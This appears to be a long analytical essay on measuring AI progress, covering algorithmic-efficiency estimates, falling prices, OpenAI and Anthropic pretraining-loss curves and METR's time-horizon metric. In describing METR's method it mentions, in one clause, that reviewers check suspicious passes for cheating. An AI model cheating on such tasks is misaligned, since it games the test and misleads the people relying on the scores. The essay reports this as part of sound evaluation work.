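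Scher's estimates describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to repeat a known result falls. Frontier progress is how much further a developer can get with better methods and the same compute. Catch-up can be faster, partly because of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so it can't save compute this way.

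DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 a model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. A critic of the method predicted a 13-fold reduction instead. Checking either forecast requires the 2025 version of the index, because its makers can change the mix of benchmarks.

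### A statistical model with a time term

A second method uses all the models at once and doesn't depend on a few record-setters. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, tested on text from Wikipedia and newspapers. They added time to the scaling law:

L = (A/N^a) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^b) × e^(−qt)

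Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q measure how fast the two penalties shrink as methods improve. The amount of data needed for a fixed data penalty halves every (b/q) × ln 2 years, and the number of parameters needed for a fixed parameter penalty halves every (a/p) × ln 2 years. Because compute is proportional to parameters times data, the two halving rates add. If the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the data every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

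After comparing about 90 versions of the model, the group estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the required compute fell by a factor of 2.7 each year (range 1.8 to 6.3). Extrapolating the trend over the whole period gave a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. No comparison in their data shows a gain that large, and they warned that small models trained with modern methods might not show it either.

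This method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Suppose two developers get the same result in the same year, one with good software and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the other with poor software and 10²⁵. The fit treats their software as equal, so the tenfold difference in compute appears to have had no effect. As a result, the fit attributes too much of the long-term improvement to the passage of time. If the developers with the best software also use the most compute, it attributes too little.

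In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) makes a first estimate that this bias overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. The fitted data exponent b is around 0.04, compared with 0.366 in the refitted Chinchilla law, which is based on runs that used the same methods. Because the estimated rate is q/b, an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Dividing the continuous rate by nine would reduce a yearly factor of 2.7 to about 1.1.

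That correction is probably too large. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues mostly left out E, the part of the loss that no predictor could remove, and leaving it out can by itself lower the fitted exponents. They report that this didn't change their halving times. Still, the example shows that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the formula fits the data well.

### Separating compute from software with model families

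Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, handled this problem in two steps. They first combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model, an early form of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b now stands for the quality of a model's software. They estimated k within families of models that share the same methods and data, so that only compute varies. Three families had enough data: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so software progress was

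e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 6 a year

The result depends heavily on k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds. When k is smaller, more of the improvement is attributed to software. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. Together, the 95% intervals for the three families run from 1 to 50. The group also drew lines through the models that used the least compute, which gave a median of about 10 a year. They considered this method less reliable because its estimates ranged from 2 to 400.

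### Retraining old and new recipes

Researchers can avoid relying on other developers' choices by training models themselves with an old recipe and a new one. They use several compute budgets for each recipe and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Hernandez and Brown did something similar for image classifiers in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a reduction by a factor of 1.7 a year.

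Such experiments give much clearer evidence of what caused an improvement, but they are expensive at large scale. They also need careful tuning, because a badly tuned old recipe makes the new one look better than it is.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer with the LSTM, a leading earlier design, in this way. The Transformer was introduced in 2017 and is used in nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the loss a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to match the loss a Transformer reaches with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26, which some later discussions still quote.

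The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because its loss falls faster. With training compute C, reducible loss is proportional to 1/C^0.093 for the Transformer and 1/C^0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

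The gains from most other improvements hardly changed with scale, and they overlapped. Multiplying the gains that the group measured one at a time predicts a 21.7-fold advantage for a modern Transformer over an LSTM, but the complete recipe's advantage was only 7.9-fold. Combining savings from separate papers can therefore greatly overstate total progress.

The group extrapolated its results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

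| Change between 2012 and 2023 | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| Together | About 3,360-fold |

That is 2.1 a year. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

The total is uncertain because it is extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals of 485 and 35,860. Spread over eleven years, however, these totals correspond to factors of only 1.8 and 2.6 a year. A conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930.

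If efficiency gains depend on scale, their yearly rate also depends on the baseline, so any estimate of software progress needs a stated baseline. For example, suppose a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers uses more compute each year but the same methods. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about a factor of 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to illustrate that scale-dependent gains could also stop when compute stops growing. This matters for whether AI progress can speed itself up.

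### Better data and better models

Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments on training data, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They then trained models using combinations of old and new recipes and data.

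Loss on one fixed text would have favoured whichever training data resembled it most. Patel and Han instead used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold and the newer recipe 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so we can roughly multiply them:

12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year

Data accounted for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, because Patel and Han's earliest recipe already used a Transformer.

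A smaller project called nanochat gives a similar rate. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests splitting this into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for data. Only the learning algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed. Together they reduce it 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, though the breakdown is a guess.

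### Whether the results carry to frontier scale

Grok 4's estimated training compute is 50 million times Patel and Han's largest compute budget. Patel and Han give several reasons why data quality may matter less for such a large model. A small model wastes some of its limited capacity on poor text, while a large one can absorb much more. Frontier developers also need so many tokens that strict filtering would force them to repeat the remaining text many times. Mohri and colleagues' filtering experiments support this argument, but only for training runs far larger than today's.

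Better model recipes may matter more at large scale than the factor of 3.7 suggests. Many of them prevent training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A large run might fail without such a change, even if a small model may gain almost nothing from it. We therefore can't assume that the 3-to-1 ratio between data and model gains holds at the frontier. The experiment also didn't isolate the value of synthetic text or cover reinforcement learning, both of which are now important.

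Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, but frontier developers switched to Transformers years ago, so this figure doesn't measure how much today's methods are improving. To measure that, researchers would have to compare, for example, 2023 and 2026 training recipes at several large compute budgets, and Gundlach and colleagues' analysis stops at 2023.

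Ho argues that both explanations matter but that neither clearly accounts for the whole trend. In the year before his essay, models improved a lot without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that, because they give larger gains only when training uses more compute. Ho thinks better data is a more likely cause, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. New reinforcement learning methods could also have contributed.

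### Why the estimates differ

Ho was the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, he gives a best guess that the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of 10 each year across all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He based this on his judgement of the evidence available then, not on the output of a single model.

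| Estimate | Method | Factor a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | Scaling law with time | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Model families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2023 to 2025 | Cheapest models | 16 or 57 | Mostly 10 to 100 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | Retraining and extrapolation | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Patel and Han, 2019 to 2025 | Retraining | 1.9 | – |
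| Anson Ho, all training | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges aren't directly comparable. Gundlach and colleagues' range covers only one uncertain input, while Ho's is meant to cover everything.

The lower estimates mostly measure pretraining, while the higher ones include at least some gains from later stages, which could make a large difference. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, brought a roughly tenfold gain in compute efficiency on some benchmarks. Spread over two years, that gain multiplies the yearly average by √10, or about 3.2. If pretraining improved threefold a year over the same period, the combined improvement would be about 9.5-fold a year, close to Ho's guess.

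The estimate also depends on the test used. Developers can prepare training data that resembles popular benchmarks, which raises scores more than it improves prediction of ordinary text. If those gains don't extend to real tasks, benchmark-based estimates are too high. Distillation and longer reasoning also reduce the training compute needed to reach a score, but distillation relies on compute used for another model, and longer reasoning uses more compute for each answer.

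These differences greatly affect forecasts. If training compute grows fivefold a year for three years, effective compute grows 1,000-fold if software efficiency doubles each year, 125,000-fold if it grows tenfold, and about 16 million-fold if it grows 50-fold. Ho himself finds the implications of tenfold yearly gains hard to accept over long periods. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its training would be about a million times more efficient, even though the two models have fairly similar designs.

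The best-supported estimate for pretraining up to 2025 is that the compute needed for the same result fell by a factor of 2 to 3 a year. For all training stages together, a factor of 10 a year is plausible for the period when reasoning models arrived. A forecast that uses 10 for later years assumes that developers will keep finding improvements of that size, so it should also show the result with a factor of 2 or 3.

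### The falling price of a given score

Falling AI prices describe the cost of using a model, though people often treat them as a measure of software progress. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores at different times, using five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games of skill. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) gives the same trend since 2023 as a fall of about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 12.7-fold a year (1/0.53⁴).

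Individual examples can show much larger drops. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the price drop at roughly 725-fold. At a rate of 13-fold a year, the price would fall only 47-fold in 18 months, so this example is far from typical.

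Measuring the price per answer instead of per token can change the trend. If the price per token falls 80-fold but a newer model writes eight times as many tokens, an answer becomes only ten times cheaper. Scher found that the price per token for a given score fell about 82-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) accounts for the number of tokens and finds a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

The other choice is which causes of falling prices to include. Besides better algorithms, cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce prices. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, removing that improvement from a 13-fold annual price drop still leaves a factor of 8.7. To isolate the effect of algorithms, *The Price of Progress* looked only at open models, which many companies can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a drop of about threefold a year.

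That figure is close to the 2.7 for pretraining, but it measures something different. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the threefold gain in running models to distillation: as the best models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs. Developers who overtrain a small model even accept less efficient training to make it cheaper to run. Multiplying the growth of training compute by the 13-fold fall in price therefore doesn't give the growth of effective compute.

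## Reading the record of pretraining loss

Most estimates of software progress come from small experiments or open models. In November 2026, Pachocki of OpenAI published the losses of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its internal code. Each figure is for the base model, after pretraining and before reinforcement learning (RL). Anthropic published a similar curve twelve days later.

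OpenAI's loss barely changed between 2023 and 2025 and then fell quickly in 2026. The blogger thezvi takes this as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI's pretraining may instead have stalled and then caught up.

### What makes two losses comparable

Loss on text left out of training directly measures how well pretraining worked, without anyone having to write questions, grade answers or choose a prompt. A model can lower its loss on its training text by memorising it, but on new text it has to rely on patterns that carry over.

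Pachocki also describes prediction as compression, because good predictions make it possible to store text in fewer bits. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code was roughly 0.91 nats per token, or 1.31 bits. An ideal compressor would need about 164 kilobytes to store a million tokens of that code using GPT-4's predictions, and about 137 kilobytes using those of a model with a loss of 0.76 nats per token.

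Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on RL. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), reasoning at length before answering doesn't lower loss either. If the test is sound, a lower loss must therefore come from more compute, a better method or better data in pretraining.

Comparing losses fairly requires testing every model on the same text, with the same tokeniser or a correction for the difference. OpenAI used the cl100k tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For GPT-4o it switched to o200k, which has about twice as many distinct tokens. A larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the predictions are equally good.

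The test text must also stay out of the training data. If a model had memorised 5% of the test tokens and predicted the rest as well as GPT-4, its loss would be 0.86 instead of 0.91. Testing on private code reduces this risk. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff who call the internal codebase their best held-out text because they know it isn't public. They joke that "a model is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single repository that holds a company's code.

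### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

On thezvi's reading of the chart, pretraining loss changed little from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in February 2026 and continued through GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model has an even lower loss.

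Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Their best fit puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

The factor of 7.1 is fragile because it comes from dividing by a small number, the earlier slope of 0.022. The earlier decline was also uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as 3.6 years of decline at the fitted rate, and then hardly changed for almost three years. Without GPT-3.5, the earlier slope would be closer to zero and the ratio much larger.

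Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the later slope at four to ten times the earlier one, depending on how one fits the trend. If the later slope is 0.156 in each case, the earlier slope is 0.039 for a ratio of four and 0.016 for a ratio of ten.

The trend also depends on which models are included. GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. A line through only the record-low losses, like the line through the cheapest models in the previous section, would therefore place part of the 2026 improvement in early 2025. The later slope is also based on only about nine months of releases, so the figure of 0.156 a year is partly an extrapolation.

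I would quote the change in nats instead of the ratio. At the fitted rate, loss fell by about 0.12 nats in nine months, after nearly three years in which most new models were little better than GPT-4.

### From loss to effective compute

Under a scaling law, loss falls by less each year when effective compute grows exponentially. A straight line on METR's chart would therefore require effective compute to grow faster than exponentially, and a line that bends downwards requires even faster growth.

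To find out how much more, we can turn the scaling law around. If loss falls from L₀ to L₁, effective compute must have grown by a factor of

((L₀ − E) / (L₁ − E))^(1/g)

As before, E is the irreducible part of the loss and g is the exponent on compute. OpenAI's published losses don't determine either number for its code, but E should be below 0.68 if Pachocki's expectation is realistic.

Take a fall from 0.91 to 0.76, with E = 0.5 and the exponent of 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla law. Reducible loss drops from 0.41 to 0.26, a ratio of 1.58. Raising 1.58 to the power of 1/0.178 gives 13, so the fall would take 13 times as much effective compute. Other assumptions give very different answers:

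| E | Exponent 0.178 (refitted Chinchilla law) | Exponent 0.093 (Gundlach and colleagues' Transformers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 times | 6.9 times |
| 0.3 | 4.9 times | 21 times |
| 0.5 | 13 times | 134 times |
| 0.6 | 41 times | 1,230 times |

A given fall in loss also takes a larger increase in compute when the starting loss is lower. With E = 0.5 and an exponent of 0.178, the same fall of 0.15 takes 7.8 times the compute if it starts from 0.99, and 49 times if it starts from 0.80.

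A range from 3 to 1,230 is almost useless, but OpenAI's own data can narrow it. Lockwood's notes quote OpenAI staff as saying that each whole GPT number conventionally marks a hundredfold step, which makes half a number a tenfold step. Suppose that GPT-4 did have ten times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. Both models used the same tokeniser, so their losses of 0.99 and 0.91 are comparable. For any chosen E, they now determine the exponent:

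| E | Exponent implied by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 140 times |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 200 times |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 360 times |
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 760 times |

The range is much narrower because a higher E now comes with a higher exponent, and their effects partly cancel out. This check also counts against the Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 here, because getting that value from a tenfold step would require an E of about 0.75, which is above the losses that Pachocki expects.

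The result is still rough, because the tenfold step comes from a naming convention rather than a disclosed figure, and the published losses are rounded. With E = 0.5, rounding alone allows anything from 130 to 1,300 times.

Ordinary trends since GPT-4 would have produced growth of well over 360 times, more than enough to reach 0.76 without any acceleration. The largest models of 2026 use perhaps 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 65 times GPT-4's estimated training compute. Software progress of 2 to 3 times a year multiplies that by 13 to 58 over 3.7 years, for a total of 850 to 3,800 times.

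If GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4's loss, most of the 360-fold gain appeared within about a year. Fivefold growth in training compute, combined with two- to threefold software progress, would account for only a 10- to 15-fold gain in that period.

### Recovery from a stall

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information largely explains the jump. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, it was also common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during the two years before.

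In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used chips that had become available in the meantime. gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a training run of three or four months. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming to have proved it, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

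The compute estimate supports gw. If a developer goes years without training a better base model while chips and methods keep improving, it can then make several years of progress in a few months. Its losses will show a sharp break even if the underlying research advanced at a constant rate.

Plotting loss against release date can exaggerate the effect. If a developer builds several products on one base model, the chart stays flat until the next base model is ready. This could make steady research look as if it had stopped and then suddenly sped up.

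### Larger runs and better methods

Recovery explains why the gains came late, but not how much compute and methods each contributed. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would largely answer this. If old and new models lay on one curve, larger runs would explain the fall in loss. If the new models lay below the old curve, better methods or data must have contributed, and the horizontal gap between the curves would measure the compute saved. OpenAI hasn't published the FLOP figures, so outsiders can't draw this chart.

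Better methods can bring large gains. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic reports matching the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP. The training run used about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute and cost around $0.5 million. Magic says it then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and beat every public open base model on perplexity tests.

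If OpenAI had found a tenfold saving all at once, its loss under the calibrated law with E = 0.5 would be 0.84 instead of 0.91. That difference of 0.07 is a little under half of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76. But Magic compares itself with open models, and OpenAI may already have been using some of the same improvements.

Part of the fall in loss on OpenAI's codebase could come from training on more code, which would improve the model less on other text. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. A second fixed test, on prose for example, would show how much of the fall is specific to code.

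### Research done with AI

The explanation with the largest consequences is that AI systems now help improve pretraining. The best evidence for such a speed-up comes from Anthropic. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) summarises METR's finding that progress there has become about twice as fast, although growth in training compute has not sped up. METR guesses that AI is the main reason.

That finding concerns capability scores, which also reflect RL. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests another explanation, that Anthropic may have moved to large-scale RL later than OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. This explanation can't account for OpenAI's break in *loss*, which comes before any RL, but it weakens the case that AI assistance caused the doubling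 at Anthropic.

Even a real doubling of research speed would not produce METR's slope. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software progress is 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 12.5-fold. With E = 0.5 and the calibrated exponent, loss then falls from 0.91 by 0.07 in the first year. If research goes twice as fast, software progress becomes 2.5², or 6.25-fold, and loss falls by 0.10, which is still less than the observed rate of 0.156.

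AI assistance may well have contributed to the 2026 drop in loss, but on these numbers it wouldn't explain the drop without saved-up compute or research as well. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think the 2026 drop was that avalanche.

The next models should help to distinguish between these explanations. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.69, in the middle of Pachocki's window, would take about 58 times more effective compute under the same law. That would take 18 to 21 months if effective compute grows 10 to 15 times a year, but only about five months if loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year. A developer that was only catching up should slow towards the 18-to-21-month pace, although it may still have some unused compute.

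### A measurement artefact

According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits there is little test data.

A small sample makes the level of loss unreliable, because a few unusual files can raise or lower the average. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since every model is tested on the same files. The sample could create a false trend only if it favoured newer models. Leakage could do that, but a model no better than GPT-4 would have to memorise about a sixth of the test tokens perfectly to lower its loss from 0.91 to 0.76.

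The change of tokeniser is a more concrete problem. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for it. Suppose they don't. If the new tokeniser splits the code into 5% fewer tokens and GPT-5.2's published loss is 0.90 (both numbers are invented), its loss would be 0.855 when measured in GPT-4's tokens. Loss would have fallen by 0.055 since GPT-4, not 0.01, and pretraining in those years would look much less stagnant.

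A correction like this would make the break less sharp, but it couldn't remove the fall in 2026, because the tokeniser changed in 2024. It would also raise the estimated effective compute. The model with a loss of 0.76 would have a loss of 0.722 in GPT-4's tokens, and with E = 0.5 the required increase in effective compute since GPT-4 would rise from 360-fold to about 2,800-fold, near the top of the range that ordinary trends could produce. OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty by publishing loss per byte of code, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

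Recovery from a stall is the best supported of these explanations. It fits what people knew about OpenAI's pretraining, and the total gain since GPT-4 is no larger than several years of ordinary growth would produce. Correcting for measurement problems could change the estimated size of the break considerably, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

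The two companies used different test data, so a lower loss for one doesn't mean its model is better. We also can't divide one slope by the other. E and the exponent both depend on the text, so a fall of 0.1 may take far more compute on one text than on another. Comparing only the shapes of the two curves is safer.

The shapes fit gw's account fairly well. METR found a doubling of research speed at Anthropic, yet OpenAI has the sharper break in loss. If AI assistance were the main cause of such breaks, we might expect Anthropic to have the sharper one. But if Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, a stall at OpenAI can't be the full explanation. Larger runs, better data and help from AI could have contributed at both companies.

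### Gains that loss misses

GPT-4o and o3 both come from the period when OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o, from May 2024, a score of 128.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and o3, from April 2025, a score of 147.1. The 90% intervals are 124 to 131 and 145 to 149, so the difference is far larger than the uncertainty. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the difference equals about 16 months of progress. OpenAI had trained o3 with RL to reason at length before answering, and pretraining loss doesn't reflect that training.

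GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than earlier models but scored only 137.6, more than nine points below o3, which came out seven weeks later. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 with about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

The trends in loss and capability also broke at different times. In Epoch AI's data, the best scores rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's pretraining loss has no matching break in 2024. Techkoll reports that when the loss began to fall faster in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching break.

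Researchers at METR hypothesize that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to work through a problem before answering. Benchmarks that let models write as much as they need reward this skill as well as good prediction. A developer could therefore raise its scores for a time with little change in loss, and later lower its loss without a matching jump in scores. According to Techkoll, Kaplan likewise writes that large-scale RL brought big gains on the ECI and almost no change in loss.

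In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any change in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data.

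So roughly half of the progress in those models would remain if their base models stopped improving. Ivanov isn't sure this holds for closed models, or would hold if a limit on loss led developers to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

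## Choosing a scale for capability

Much of what reinforcement learning adds doesn't show up in loss, so most claims about growing capability rely on test results instead. Whether those results look exponential depends on the scale. The same series of models can seem to speed up when charted in hours, improve steadily in index points, and slow down in percentages.

### Why percentages can't show exponential growth

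A score that starts at 10% and doubles every year reaches 80% after three years and can't double again. Any percentage score has to flatten near the top, even if the models keep improving at the same rate. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

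Many tests also have a floor. With four options per question, guessing earns 25%, as Ho and colleagues note. A rise from 26% to 52% doubles the score, but as a share of the range above the floor, it is a rise from 1% to 36%. Neither ratio measures how much more capable the model has become.

Between a benchmark's floor and ceiling, how fast the score rises depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. A small improvement in the model can take the score from almost zero to almost perfect if the questions are about equally hard, but it adds only a few points if their difficulty varies widely.

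### Building the time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues proposed measuring a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a task takes a person (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). This scale has no upper limit. METR maintains the measurements.

1. **Time people on each task.** METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people need 2 hours and 4.5 hours, the task's length is √(2 × 4.5), or 3 hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.
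2. **Run the model.** It attempts each task about six to eight times. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.
3. **Fit a curve.** For a task of length t, the predicted chance of success is

   σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's passes and failures. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ gives 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon.

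tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's first results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the curve, with a β of about 0.815:

| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. The model usually finishes several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its even odds of success are an average across tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Solving a thousand one-hour problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work.

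### Why 50% and 80% horizons can diverge

From the same curve, the 80% horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on β, the steepness of the curve. A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours if β is 1, but 48 minutes if β is 0.6. If a new model does better on long tasks but still fails some short ones, its 50% horizon can double while its 80% horizon stays the same. By tdo's figures, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 49% longer than that of OpenAI's earlier o3, while its 80% horizon was 25% longer.

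Failures on very easy tasks can distort both the 50% and 80% time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a test with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The analyst counted every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success and refitted the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the easy failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

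The same analysis compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best used a single β for all models. With a shared β, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model, so some of the divergence in METR's published figures may be noise in the estimated slopes.

Anyone who needs near-certain success would prefer a 99% horizon. GPT-5's curve would put it at about 29 seconds, but the data don't support extrapolating that far. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

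### Doubling times and yearly factors

To measure growth, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, as Epoch AI does for training compute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives these trends for the 50% horizon:

| Trend | Doubling time in days | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 (107 to 161) | 6.9 times (4.8 to 10.6) |
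| Since 2023, with the previous set of tasks | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 4.6 times (3.3 to 7.1) |

The long trend combines results from two versions of the test, because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning them on the new tasks.

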